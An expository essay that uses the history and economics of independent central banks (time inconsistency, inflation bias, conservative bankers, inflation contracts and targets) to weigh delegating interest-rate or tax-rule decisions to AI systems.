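# Central bank independence as a precedent for delegating economic policy to AI systems

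## What independent central banks do, and what an AI policy designer is

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and, in most rich democracies, sets its short-term interest rate. Central bank independence means that law and practice protect the bank's decisions from instruction by elected politicians. *Central Banks* (van 't Klooster 2025), a survey chapter for lawyers and political theorists, describes the usual pattern, in which power rests with a committee of unelected officials who serve long fixed terms and can be removed only for serious misconduct. It also reports that at least 78 national constitutions refer to the status of the central bank.

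Governments gave up this power deliberately. The usual reasoning is that politicians facing an election may put voters' short-term comfort ahead of longer-term goals, while unelected experts are more likely to stick to those goals. *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* (Morris, 2025) sets out this reasoning before criticising it. Economists have a more precise version of the argument, based on time inconsistency, which means that the policy that is best to promise may no longer be best to carry out once people have acted on the promise.

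In the study of delegation, the principal is the party that hands over a task, here the legislature acting for voters, and the agent is the party that carries it out, here the central bank. The agent need not be human. An AI policy designer is an AI system that proposes or sets economic rules, such as tax schedules or interest-rate rules, by optimising a stated objective. Someone defines a good result, usually as a formula, and the system searches for the rule that scores best on it. Independent central banks are the obvious place to look for a precedent because they are the best-known case of elected governments handing economic decisions to an agent that voters cannot remove.

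### How an interest rate reaches prices and jobs

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, sets a target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. According to the Fed's public explainer *Monetary Policy*, the chain of effects starts with the balances that banks hold in accounts at the Fed. Banks use these balances to settle payments with one another, and the Fed pays interest on them. A bank that can earn 4 percent by leaving its money at the Fed has little reason to lend it at 3.5 percent, so when the Fed raises the rate it pays, the overnight rate goes up too.

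Rates on short-term and floating-rate loans respond quickly. A firm with a $2 million floating-rate loan pays $5,000 more a year after a rise of a quarter of a percentage point. Rates on long-term loans depend more on expectations, because a lender who fixes a rate for many years has to guess where the short rate will go. This is why a central banker's remarks about next year can move mortgage rates today. Higher rates also tend to lower share and house prices and strengthen the dollar, which makes American goods more expensive abroad.

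All of this reduces spending. Households put off buying cars and houses, and firms drop projects that no longer cover the cost of borrowing. Demand weakens relative to what the economy can produce, sellers find it harder to raise prices, and inflation slows. Firms also hire fewer people. A cut in the rate raises both inflation and hiring.

The hard part of the job is therefore deciding how much lost output a given fall in inflation is worth, and how fast to bring inflation down. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, a 1994 conference paper by the economists Debelle and Fischer, gives the example of the Bundesbank, the German central bank. By 1991 the bank knew that inflation was rising. Raising short-term rates to, say, 15 percent would have prevented some of the inflation but reduced output, and the bank chose a more gradual course. In the autumn of 1993, with Germany in recession,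 it had to decide whether to cut rates quickly. It chose not to, and the recovery was slower as a result.

Committee members who share a goal and a set of statistics can still disagree. The Fed raised its rate in September 2026, for the first time in three years, and on 28 October held it at 3.75 to 4 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026) quotes the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, as saying that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since September, "much as we would expect". The vote was ten to two, and both dissenters wanted another rise. Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026) reports that Warsh thinks rising productivity may let the economy grow faster without as much inflation, while some of his colleagues worry that strong demand is already driving prices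 up. The committee had to set a rate in October even though the data could not settle that dispute.

Central banks have other tools and duties. In December 2008 the Fed cut its rate almost to zero, but the economy still needed support. The Fed then made public statements about how long rates would stay low, and over six years it bought roughly $3.7 trillion of longer-term securities to push down long-term rates. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks and lend to them in a panic. But the democratic case for independence has always centred on monetary policy, especially regular interest-rate decisions.

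### Goals, instruments and accountability

A mandate is the legal statement of what the agent must pursue. It is narrow if it names one measurable aim and broad if it names several. Congress gave the Fed a broad mandate to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The statute contains no instruction for when these aims conflict.

Debelle and Fischer introduced a distinction that the literature has used ever since. A central bank has goal independence when it can choose the aim of policy, for instance by deciding that steady prices matter less than steady output. It has instrument independence when it can choose the means, such as the interest rate, even if someone else sets the aim. Their example of a bank with only instrument independence was the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which chose its own methods for meeting goals set in a contract with the government.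 A central bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither, apart from some technical choices about how to meet the target.

Accountability has three parts: the agent discloses its decisions, answers for them to a body that can question it, and faces consequences. Debelle and Fischer describe the last two when they write that a central bank can be accountable either by having to justify its behaviour or by facing a penalty for bad outcomes. Both depend on disclosure, since nobody can question or punish a decision they do not know about.

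Britain makes its central bank answerable for missing the inflation target without imposing any penalty. The governor of the Bank of England and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, must exchange open letters if inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target in either direction. HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026) is one of these letters, dated 30 April. Inflation had reached 3.3 percent in March against a target of 2 percent, the governor had written to explain, and the Chancellor replied. In New Zealand, the governor was personally answerable to the government for meeting the contract. The Bundesbank of the early 1990s, by contrast, did not have to account for its behaviour to the German legislature.

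### Four central banks compared

The present British system dates from 1997. Bank Underground's *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, recounts that the government announced that year that the Bank would have operational independence to meet an inflation target that the government set, and that a Monetary Policy Committee of internal and external members would decide by majority vote. Parliament wrote this into the *Bank of England Act 1998*. The Act also amended an older law that allowed the Treasury to give the Bank directions, adding the words "except in relation to monetary policy". The Bank must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. The Treasury must define price stability at least once every twelve months, as HM Treasury's *HMT monetary policy remit* explains. Reeves (2024),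 in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, confirmed the definition as a 2 percent annual rise in consumer prices.

In the United States, the committee that sets interest rates also chose the inflation target. Congress legislated for "stable prices", and the Federal Open Market Committee, whose twelve voters are the Fed's governors and five presidents of its regional banks, decided that this meant inflation of 2 percent a year. The European Central Bank (ECB) also sets its own figure for the price stability that the European Union's treaties require. Its founders could model it on the Bundesbank, which *Strategy and Tactics of Monetary Policy*, a paper from the same conference as Debelle and Fischer's, calls a role model for other European banks.

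| Central bank | Who sets the goal | Who sets the rate | What protects the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Congress names the aims; the rate-setting committee chose the 2 percent figure | Federal Open Market Committee, twelve votes | Governors serve staggered 14-year terms; the president may remove them only "for cause" |
| Bank of England, after 1997 | Parliament puts price stability first; the Treasury defines it | Monetary Policy Committee, by majority vote | The Treasury may not give directions on monetary policy |
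| European Central Bank | EU treaties name price stability; the ECB defines it | Governing Council | Long fixed terms; dismissal only for serious misconduct |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, after 1989 | Government and bank agree the target | The bank itself | The contract fixes the target and leaves the method to the bank |

The legal protections in the last column depend on the willingness of courts and governments to respect them. President Trump has been trying since August 2025 to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denies. She says the real reason is interest rates. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to block the removal while her lawsuit continues (Khaleej Times, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook*, 2026). The majority held that she had not had a proper chance to answer the charge, and left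 open whether the charge would be sufficient cause. The White House then set up a panel to hear the case in December. In November, Cook refused to attend (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

Australia has a looser arrangement than any of the four. Morris explains that if the treasurer and the Reserve Bank of Australia cannot agree, the government can impose its own policy, but it must accept responsibility in writing and put both sides' statements before each house of parliament. No government has ever used this power, but it still matters because ministers have occasionally threatened to use it and because it gives the final decision on interest rates to people whom voters can dismiss.

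The second column is a simplification. According to the Fed's website, Congress specifies the goals and the Federal Reserve has operational independence in pursuing them. Debelle and Fischer thought the wording of the same statute was so vague that the Fed had considerable goal independence. Both descriptions are fair, because the aim of policy takes shape in stages, which Van 't Klooster sets out. A legislature writes a general mandate. Someone, usually the central bank, turns it into a measurable objective and ranks the aims. The bank then adopts a strategy, choosing what it will try to control and with which tools. Its committee sets the rate at regular meetings, and its traders carry out the decision in the markets. Governments have little part in the middle stages. Elected governments typically have no say in strategy reviews, such as those the Fed finished in 2020 and the ECB in 2021.

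### Three roles for an AI system

An AI system could enter this sequence at different points, and the arguments about central banks apply differently at each.

An AI system acting as an adviser might forecast inflation or recommend an interest rate, but people make the decision. The committee can ignore the advice and is accountable for the result either way. This raises practical questions about how good the advice is and how heavily the committee comes to rely on it, but the principal has delegated no new authority.

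When the system sets an instrument, it works towards a goal that someone else has fixed. The Treasury sets a target of 2 percent inflation, and the system picks the interest rate, which takes effect without a vote. This is instrument independence without goal independence, which the Bank of England has had since 1997, and it is where the central bank precedent fits most closely. Van 't Klooster thinks the standard justification, which treats central bankers as officials using defined tools for defined ends, also fits best at this stage, though not perfectly. A central bank never fully knows the state of the economy or the effects of its own actions, so its strategy rarely dictates one answer. The October vote at the Fed illustrates this, and an AI system in the same position would face the same gaps in the evidence.

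The comparison depends on the AI system having some discretion, meaning that it chooses policy afresh each time. If the legislature fixed a formula that gave the interest rate for every state of the economy, the system would have nothing left to decide. Debelle and Fischer made this point about human institutions, arguing that a country needs no independent central bank to carry out a pure rule, "just a technical institute". Ordinary software could do that work, and any justification needed would have to come from whoever chose the formula.

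In the third role, the system designs the rule itself, and the term AI policy designer fits this role best. How much precedent there is depends on the rule. A system that designed an interest-rate rule under a mandate from the legislature would have some precedent, because it would be doing something like what the Fed and the ECB do in their strategy reviews. However, van 't Klooster regards the wide discretion that central banks already have as a problem.

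A system that designs tax schedules is much less like a central bank. An interest-rate decision yields one number, which the committee can revise within weeks. A tax schedule is a general rule that fixes what each person owes at each level of income, and in a democracy the legislature votes on it. Its main effect is to move income between groups, and it does so openly. Under the standard account of delegation to central banks, the legislature makes the major distributional choices when it delegates the task, and the central bank works within them. That division is hard to apply to a tax schedule, because little would remain to delegate without the choice of who pays more and who pays less.

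A reasonable reply is that the legislature could write the objective, including how much a dollar to a poor household counts against a dollar to a rich one, and leave the system to find the tax schedule that best meets it. In principle, the system would then have instrument independence, as a central bank does, but over tax rates instead of the interest rate. But legislators seldom agree on such weights in the abstract. They bargain over the schedule line by line, and the weights are whatever the bargain implies. The system would need the weights in advance, which parliaments are not used to setting, and if they leave them vague, the system or its builders will choose them.

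The setter's role is also less distinct from the designer's than this may suggest. Morris argues that raising interest rates already sacrifices jobs to keep prices stable and moves wealth from labour to capital. If she is right, central banks have been making large distributional choices. That would weaken the precedent for the setter's role but would not strengthen the case for a system that designs taxes.

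The roles of adviser and designer can also blur in practice. A system that proposes a tax schedule for parliament to vote on is legally an adviser. But if members cannot follow how the system arrived at the schedule, or say what would happen if they changed it, their vote may add little, and the system will in effect be the designer.

Fifty years of argument about central banks have produced several principles that are supposed to justify delegating economic decisions to unelected officials. Which of these principles would still hold if an AI system set or designed economic rules?

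## Independence as a way to keep promises

The best-known economic argument for independent central banks is that elected governments cannot credibly promise low inflation, and that letting someone else set interest rates solves the problem. The argument grew out of a case for fixed rules for money, and its early proponents distrusted independent experts.

### The older case for rules

During the Depression, the University of Chicago economist Henry Simons (1936) accepted in *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* that some officials, such as health authorities, need wide discretion, but thought such discretion "utterly inappropriate in the money field". If firms cannot predict what the monetary authorities will do, every business venture becomes partly a bet on monetary policy.

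Simons considered two rules. The simpler one fixed the total quantity of money. A legislature could enact it while delegating little power, and carrying it out would take almost no judgment. But people sometimes hoard money and sometimes spend it quickly, so the same quantity can support very different amounts of spending. They can also switch to close substitutes, such as savings accounts. He therefore chose, for the time being, a rule that kept a price index stable, and gave the job to the Treasury. He expected the rule to be partly self-enforcing, because firms would plan on stable prices once they believed the Treasury could deliver them.

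Milton Friedman, also at Chicago, wanted the quantity of money to grow at a constant rate. In *Monetary Policy Structures*, Friedman (1984) told members of Congress that growth of 3 percent a year would have spared the country the inflation of the previous two decades. He said the rule would also have turned the Fed into a modest accounting agency, and "you might as well replace it with a computer". He thought the Fed had never adopted the rule because officials easily persuade themselves that a policy that makes them unimportant is bad for the country. Friedman also opposed central bank independence. He found it intolerable in a democracy that unelected people could cause a major inflation or recession, and would have preferred to put the Fed inside the Treasury or, better still, abolish it.

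*Mac or PC?* (Mankiw, 2007) reproduces one of Friedman's last interviews, in which he said that he still wanted a computer to run monetary policy, though it depended "on how the computer is programmed". He had in mind a program that increased M2, a broad measure of money that includes most bank deposits, by 3 to 5 percent a year. He conceded that a wise and talented manager would occasionally do better, but thought this would be rare.

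Friedman's computer is a poor precedent for an AI policy designer because it would have had no discretion. An AI system that studies the economy and decides each time what the interest rate should be is much closer to the talented manager Friedman did not want the country to have to rely on.

The case for rules had a logical weakness, which Stanley Fischer describes in *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*. If a rule prescribes a good policy, a policymaker with discretion can adopt the same policy and still change course when circumstances change. Discretion therefore seemed at least as good as any rule. Friedman answered that policymakers know too little about how strongly and how soon their actions work to use discretion well. This argument weakens as knowledge improves, so a sufficiently capable AI system might overcome it.

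### Why the best promise gets broken

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that a policymaker who always chooses the best action for the current situation ends up with a worse result than one who follows a good rule. Their argument holds even when everyone agrees on the goal and policymakers know exactly what their actions will do.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government announces that it will never build dams or levees. People know it will change its mind when there are houses to protect, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. Patents pose a similar problem. Once someone has invented a product, society gains by letting anyone copy it, but inventors who expect this have less reason to invent.

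The general argument needs only two periods. Policy in the second period affects welfare directly, and it also affects what people do in the first period, because they expect it. By the second period, those decisions have already been made, so a policymaker who chooses afresh ignores the policy's effect on them. Kydland and Prescott call the resulting policy "consistent" because the policymaker would never want to depart from it. It is worse than the best plan unless the ignored effect is zero.

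They stress that such policymakers are neither short-sighted nor "stupid or evil". The policymakers take the whole future into account, but cannot make their successors consider how expectations of later policy affect people's decisions today. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so conflict between groups is not the cause.

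Greater intelligence would therefore not remove the problem. An AI system that knew the economy perfectly and calculated the best interest rate afresh each month would be in the same position as the policymaker in Kydland and Prescott's paper. Their analysis covers tax rates as well as monetary policy (Nobel Prize, 2004), so a system that designed taxes would face the same problem. One of their examples is a tax on the "excessive" profits of oil companies. Such a tax does not reduce the number of wells already drilled, so it always looks harmless to a government that chooses the best policy afresh each time, but companies that expect the tax drill fewer wells.

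### The inflation bias, worked through

Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed Kydland and Prescott's example of inflation and unemployment into the model that most later work uses. A simple version has two equations. The first describes how inflation affects output:

output gap = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people. Expected inflation has no such effect.

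The second equation describes what the policymaker wants to avoid:

loss = ½ × inflation² + ½ × w × (output gap − k)²

The number w is the weight on output relative to inflation, and k is how far above normal the policymaker would like output to be. Barro and Gordon set the target above normal output because income taxes and unemployment pay lead people to work less than would be best for society. Even a policymaker who shares the public's preferences would therefore like more output than the economy normally produces.

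The policymaker acts after people have formed their expectations. A little more inflation then costs an amount proportional to inflation itself and brings output closer to the target. The policymaker stops when the two effects balance:

inflation = w × b × (k − output gap)

People understand this, so they expect the rate the policymaker will choose. There is no surprise, the output gap is zero, and inflation equals w × b × k. This is the inflation bias, the extra inflation that results when policymakers cannot bind themselves and the public knows it.

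Suppose that w is 0.5, b is 1 and k is 4, so the policymaker wants output 4 percent above normal. The formula gives inflation of 2 percent. The table compares this with what happens if the government promises zero inflation and people believe it.

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the policymaker keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
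| People believe the promise and the policymaker breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Nobody believes the promise | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Nobody believes the promise, but the policymaker keeps it | 2 | 0 | −2 | 9 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation and the policymaker keeps it, the loss is 4, all of it from output being below the target. Breaking the promise reduces the loss to 2.67, because the extra output is worth some inflation. But people who can work this out will not believe the promise. They expect 2 percent inflation, and the policymaker delivers it, because refusing would cause a recession and raise the loss to 9. The economy ends up with 2 percent inflation, no extra output and a loss of 6. If the policymaker had been unable to break the promise, the loss would have been 4.

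Governments are tempted to create unexpected inflation to reduce the real value of their debt, as well as to create jobs. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, calculated that with about $1 trillion of American public debt in 1981, one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth roughly $10 billion to the government. By comparison, the Fed's creation of money brought in about $8 billion that year.

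### Reputation as an alternative to delegation

The model so far treats each year in isolation, but a government that breaks a promise faces the same public the next year. Barro and Gordon (1983) assume that people trust the government until it breaks its word, then expect the higher, discretionary rate of inflation for one year before trusting it again.

In the example, breaking the promise reduces this year's loss from 4 to 2.67, a drop of 1.33. Next year nobody believes the policymaker, and the loss is 6 instead of 4, an increase of 2. The policymaker will therefore keep the promise if they give next year's losses at least two-thirds the weight of this year's. A less patient policymaker, who gives next year's losses only 40 percent of the weight, can still credibly promise inflation of 0.5 percent, but nothing lower.

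These results depend on the model's assumptions. Barro and Gordon assumed that the benefit of surprise inflation grows linearly. In their model, the gain from breaking a zero-inflation promise exactly equals the following year's punishment, so a policymaker who discounts the future at all will break it. The lowest inflation rate that people will believe is then between zero and the discretionary rate, and it rises as the policymaker cares less about the future. They expected governments to discount the future more heavily in wartime, which would raise inflation.

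The reputation theory also has gaps. A longer period of public distrust would deter inflation more strongly, but Barro and Gordon had no satisfactory way of determining how long it would last. The mechanism also fails if everyone knows when the game will end. In the final year, the policymaker has no future trust to lose and will inflate. People expect this, so the policymaker has no trust to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

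One argument for independence rests on reputation. Ministers facing an election may care little about inflation two years later, and they may be out of office before the public's distrust affects them. A central bank committee whose members serve long, overlapping terms has more reason to protect its reputation and no obvious final year. On this view, promises still depend on reputation, and delegation gives the job to people who care more about theirs.

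An AI system's patience would depend on how its builders specified and trained it, and they might make it more patient than any minister. But the public would also need to trust that the next version would keep this version's promises, and that nobody would change the objective in between.

### The Taylor rule and the defence of discretion

If promises are hard to keep, the obvious remedy is to write the policy down. The most influential formula for doing so came from John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, in 1993:

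interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

With inflation at its 2 percent target and output at its normal level, the formula gives a rate of 4 percent. If inflation is 4 percent and output is 1 percent above normal, it gives 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5, or 7.5 percent. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by a point and a half, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation. Dellas and Tavlas trace the widespread adoption of the Taylor rule in central bank practice and economic theory back through Kydland and Prescott to Simons and Friedman.

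Central banks adopted Taylor's formula as a guide and kept the right to depart from it. The columnist Caroline Baum attributed renewed interest in binding rules to the Fed's slow response to the 2008 financial crisis and the weak recovery that followed. In *Maybe a computer could replace the Fed's Janet Yellen?*, Baum (2016) recalled Friedman's proposal and suggested that he might have had a point. In November 2015 the House passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act, which would have required the Fed to describe its own rule for setting rates, compare it with a version of Taylor's formula and explain any difference. The Fed could still have set whatever rate it chose. Janet Yellen, then the Fed chair, opposed the bill, and the Senate never passed it.

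One of central bankers' two main reasons for defending discretion was that no formula anticipates every shock. Suppose a financial crisis leaves inflation at 1 percent and output 7 percent below normal. Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of −1 percent, but banks and households can hold cash instead of accepting a rate far below zero. The Fed faced this sort of difficulty after 2008 and began buying long-term securities, which the formula doesn't include.

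Their other reason was that nobody can observe normal output. Economists estimate it and often revise their estimates years later. An error of two percentage points in the output gap moves the prescribed interest rate by one point, which is four times a typical rate change. The 2 at the start of the formula is also an estimate, in this case of the equilibrium real interest rate, the rate after inflation that keeps the economy in balance.

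Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, defends instrument independence on democratic grounds. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020), he doubts that legislators could explain the equilibrium real interest rate to voters, though they could explain why low inflation is good. He concludes that the legislature should write a rule for the objective, such as a given rate of inflation, and leave the instrument to the bank.

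An AI system might weaken the argument about shocks, because it could follow a rule with thousands of conditions, while people could manage only a few. But Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple and easily understood, so that everyone would notice when a policymaker deviated from them. If outsiders cannot work out what a rule requires, they cannot tell whether the system has followed it, and the rule no longer makes a promise believable.

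### Does independence solve the problem?

Kydland and Prescott proposed that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after a two-year delay, which would make discretionary policy nearly impossible. They did not propose independent central banks. Independence became popular as a substitute for rules that nobody knew how to write. Tucker quotes the economist Lawrence Summers, who said in 1991 that institutions can "do the work of rules". Tucker thinks that neither approach explains why anyone would stick to the policy.

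Suppose that the government in the worked example hands the interest rate to an independent bank with the same preferences, so that w is still 0.5 and k is still 4. Nobody can give the bank orders, but it faces the same temptation as the government, and inflation is still 2 percent. Legal protection helps only if the bank also differs from the government, for instance by caring less about output, being rewarded for low inflation or being more patient.

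The bank might also have a lower k. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who was the Fed's vice chairman in the mid-1990s, objected that central bankers do not try to push output above its normal level. If k is zero, the formula gives no inflation bias, whatever w and b are. Bennett McCallum of Carnegie Mellon University argued in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* that even without a binding commitment, a central bank need not behave as the model assumes. It can see that the public will come to expect higher inflation, and choose not to inflate. He added in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that a bank can keep average inflation low and still respond to booms and slumps as strongly as it likes.

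These objections are damaging if the model is meant to describe how central bankers think, but they do less harm to the case for delegation. Blinder was describing officials at a bank that was already independent. Their restraint may be partly a result of that independence, and it does not show what ministers would do with the same powers. McCallum's other point is harder for supporters of independence to answer. Any commitment problem applies to the government and the central bank together, because a government that wants to break its promise may be able to change the bank's instructions.

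Both criticisms apply differently to an AI system. Barro and Gordon justified a positive k by arguing that taxes and benefits hold output below the best level. A system designed to maximise social welfare, with an accurate model of those taxes and benefits, might aim above normal output unless instructed not to. Its designers would have to build in the restraint that Blinder saw in his colleagues. The inflation-bias model may therefore describe an optimising machine better than it describes a human central banker. If the legislature or the developer can change the system's objective at will, McCallum's point about governments and central banks applies here too.

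McCallum did support independence, and his argument does not assume that policymakers want to push output above normal. *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum 2010) points out that when a central bank cuts rates, output and employment begin to rise within two or three months, but inflation does not pick up for a year or two. An impatient policymaker therefore gives too little weight to the later inflation. McCallum notes that economists of nearly every school accept this difference in timing, although they disagree about its cause. A bank insulated from day-to-day politics can weigh the later inflation along with the early gains. McCallum still wanted the bank to follow a policy rule in good times and bad, and he wanted Congress to choose the price index that the bank should keep stable.

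This version of the argument is less vulnerable to Blinder's objection than the inflation-bias model because it relies on a well-established fact about the economy and a plausible claim about politicians. It would not automatically favour delegating to an AI system. An AI system faces no elections, but if its builders judged each decision by its results over the following six months, the system would learn to prefer the early gains in output and ignore the later inflation.

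## The conservative banker and the inflation contract

If an independent bank helps only when it differs from the government, someone has to decide how it should differ. From the mid-1980s, economists treated this as a design problem. Even if a legislature cannot keep its own promises, it can choose an agent whose goals lead it to do what the legislature would have liked to promise, or set rewards that have the same effect.

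A legislature that wanted only low inflation could appoint a central banker who cared about nothing else. But a central bank also helps the economy absorb shocks, and a banker who ignores output will not do that.

### Adding shocks to the model

In the inflation-bias model of the previous section, nothing ever happens except policy. Suppose that a jump in oil prices or a failed harvest can also change output:

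output gap = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation) + shock

The shock arrives after firms and workers have agreed on wages. The central banker sees the shock and then sets inflation, so the banker can save some jobs after a bad shock by allowing extra inflation. A promise of zero inflation in all circumstances would rule this out.

As before, society's weight on output, w, is 0.5, b is 1 and k is 4. The shock averages zero and has a variance of 16, so a typical shock moves output by about 4 percent. Real shocks are usually smaller, but this size keeps the arithmetic simple. The banker's own weight on output, v, may differ from society's.

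The banker's choice follows the same formula as before, with v in place of w:

inflation = v × (4 − output gap)

The shock averages zero and people are not fooled on average, so the average output gap is zero and average inflation is 4v. People therefore expect inflation of 4v. Putting that expectation back into the first equation gives the outcome for any shock:

inflation = 4v − shock × v ÷ (1 + v)

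output gap = shock ÷ (1 + v)

The term 4v is the inflation bias, and the rest is the banker's response to the shock. Both depend on v, so a banker with a smaller bias also does less to protect output.

Society judges the results with its own weight of 0.5. Its expected loss is half the average of squared inflation, plus a quarter of the average squared distance between output and its target. This comes to:

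expected loss = 4 + 8v² + 8 × (v ÷ (1 + v))² + 4 ÷ (1 + v)²

The 4 is the loss from output averaging 4 percent less than society would like, a shortfall no monetary policy can eliminate. The 8v² is the loss from the inflation bias. The last two terms are the losses from the unstable inflation and unstable output that shocks cause.

If the banker uses the same weight as society, v is 0.5. The bias then adds 8 × 0.25, or 2, to the loss. The shocks add 0.89 through inflation and 1.78 through output, or 2.67 together. Including a constant 4 that doesn't depend on v, the total loss is 8.67.

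### Appointing someone who dislikes inflation more

Kenneth Rogoff proposed choosing a central banker whose preferences differ from society's. His 1985 paper, *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can sometimes do better by appointing someone who puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation relative to employment. Economists call this person a conservative banker, a term that refers only to inflation and not to party politics.

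In the example, a banker with a weight of 0.2 reduces average inflation from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. The bias adds only 0.32 to the loss, but the shocks add 3.00, and the total is 7.32. With a banker who cares only about inflation, and so has a weight of zero, the bias disappears, but the shocks add 4.00 and the total is 8.00, which is worse than under the moderate conservative. The table also includes a fourth arrangement, explained below, in which the banker shares society's weight but is penalized for inflation.

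| Banker | Average inflation | Inflation after a shock of −4 | Output gap after a shock of −4 | Cost of bias | Cost of shocks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's weight (0.5) | 2 | 3.33 | −2.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 8.67 |
| Conservative (0.2) | 0.8 | 1.47 | −3.33 | 0.32 | 3.00 | 7.32 |
| Cares only about inflation (0) | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Weight 0.5, with a penalty of 2 per point of inflation | 0 | 1.33 | −2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 6.67 |

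Rogoff proved that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker who shares society's weight already responds to shocks as society would like, so putting slightly more weight on inflation does almost no harm by weakening that response, and the lower average inflation is a clear gain. If the banker instead ignores output, average inflation is zero. Giving output a little weight then creates only a tiny inflation bias, which does almost no harm, while even a weak response to shocks helps. The best weight therefore lies between these extremes, and in the example it is about 0.19.

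The case for appointing a banker who cares only about inflation also depends on how large the shocks to the economy are. If the variance of shocks were 24 instead of 16, this banker would be no better than one who shared society's preferences and produced 2 percent inflation a year, and with larger shocks this banker would be worse.

One argument against letting central bankers choose their own goals is that they may choose to give unemployment too little weight. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, Walsh (1995) pointed out that a conservative banker has the same motive society had to hand policy to someone more conservative, and that person would want to do the same. With the numbers used here, society would choose a banker who puts a weight of 0.19 on unemployment, who would choose one with a weight of about 0.08, who would choose one with a weight of about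 0.04. The process ends with a banker who gives unemployment no weight, however much society cares about it. Walsh suggested that this might help explain why central bankers increasingly asked for mandates that mentioned only inflation. He noted that a bank may still choose to keep some weight on employment if it faces disturbances it cannot offset.

### Paying for low inflation

Rogoff's solution lowers inflation but weakens the response to shocks. Carl Walsh found a way to avoid this tradeoff. In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995), he treated the government as an employer and asked what reward would lead the banker to choose the best policy. In the basic model, an inflation contract does this by tying the banker's reward only to the inflation rate.

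Suppose that the banker shares society's weight of 0.5 and loses 2 units of reward for every point of inflation. One more point now costs the banker the usual amount plus 2, so the balance becomes:

inflation + 2 = 0.5 × (4 − output gap)

The right-hand side equals 2 − 0.5 × output gap. The 2s cancel, leaving:

inflation = −0.5 × output gap

Average inflation is now zero because the output gap averages zero. When a shock pushes output down, the banker still lets inflation rise by as much as society would want. The remaining loss is 2.67 from shocks plus the unavoidable 4, for a total of 6.67, the lowest in the table.

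The penalty makes the banker account for the effect on expectations that a policymaker with discretion ignores. It must equal the bias it removes, which is 2 in the example. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini generalised the result. All the versions imply that the government should leave the banker free to act once the incentives are right.

Walsh stressed that a penalty based on inflation alone gives the best result only if the banker already shares society's view of the trade-off between inflation and output. If the government imposed the penalty of 2 on the conservative banker with a weight of 0.2, prices would fall by 1.2 percent a year on average, and the loss would be 7.72. A smaller penalty of 0.8 would bring average inflation to zero, but it would not change the banker's weight of 0.2. The banker would still respond too weakly to shocks, and the loss would be 7.00.

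### Targets and overrides as substitutes

Few governments would want to negotiate such a contract, so economists looked for alternatives with the same effect. Lars Svensson proposed that the government choose an inflation target and the bank try to minimise the gap between that target and actual inflation. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson 1995) showed that in the simple model the right target has the same effect as the contract.

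A bank that dislikes inflation in proportion to its square and also pays a penalty of 2 per point behaves like a bank that dislikes the squared distance of inflation from −2, because the two losses differ only by a constant. So the government can get the contract's result by giving the bank a target of −2 percent. The bank is still tempted to raise output, so it overshoots the target by 2 points on average, and inflation averages zero. If society's ideal were 2 percent inflation, the government would announce a target of zero and get 2 percent on average.

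The best inflation target is therefore one that everybody expects the bank to miss. Svensson accepted that inflation might exceed the target on average and that the target might not be fully credible. Targets also do worse than contracts when a shock affects output for several years. In that case, a target that varies with the state of the economy can still remove the inflation bias, but inflation remains too variable unless the government also appoints a conservative banker. He still thought targets were worth having because they seemed much easier to introduce than contracts.

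Another alternative, worked out by Susanne Lohmann and cited by Walsh, leaves decisions to the conservative banker but lets the government override them when the economy is in serious trouble. The government must face a penalty for doing so, because otherwise it would override the banker every year and the inflation bias would return. But if overriding were impossible, the banker would do too little in a deep slump.

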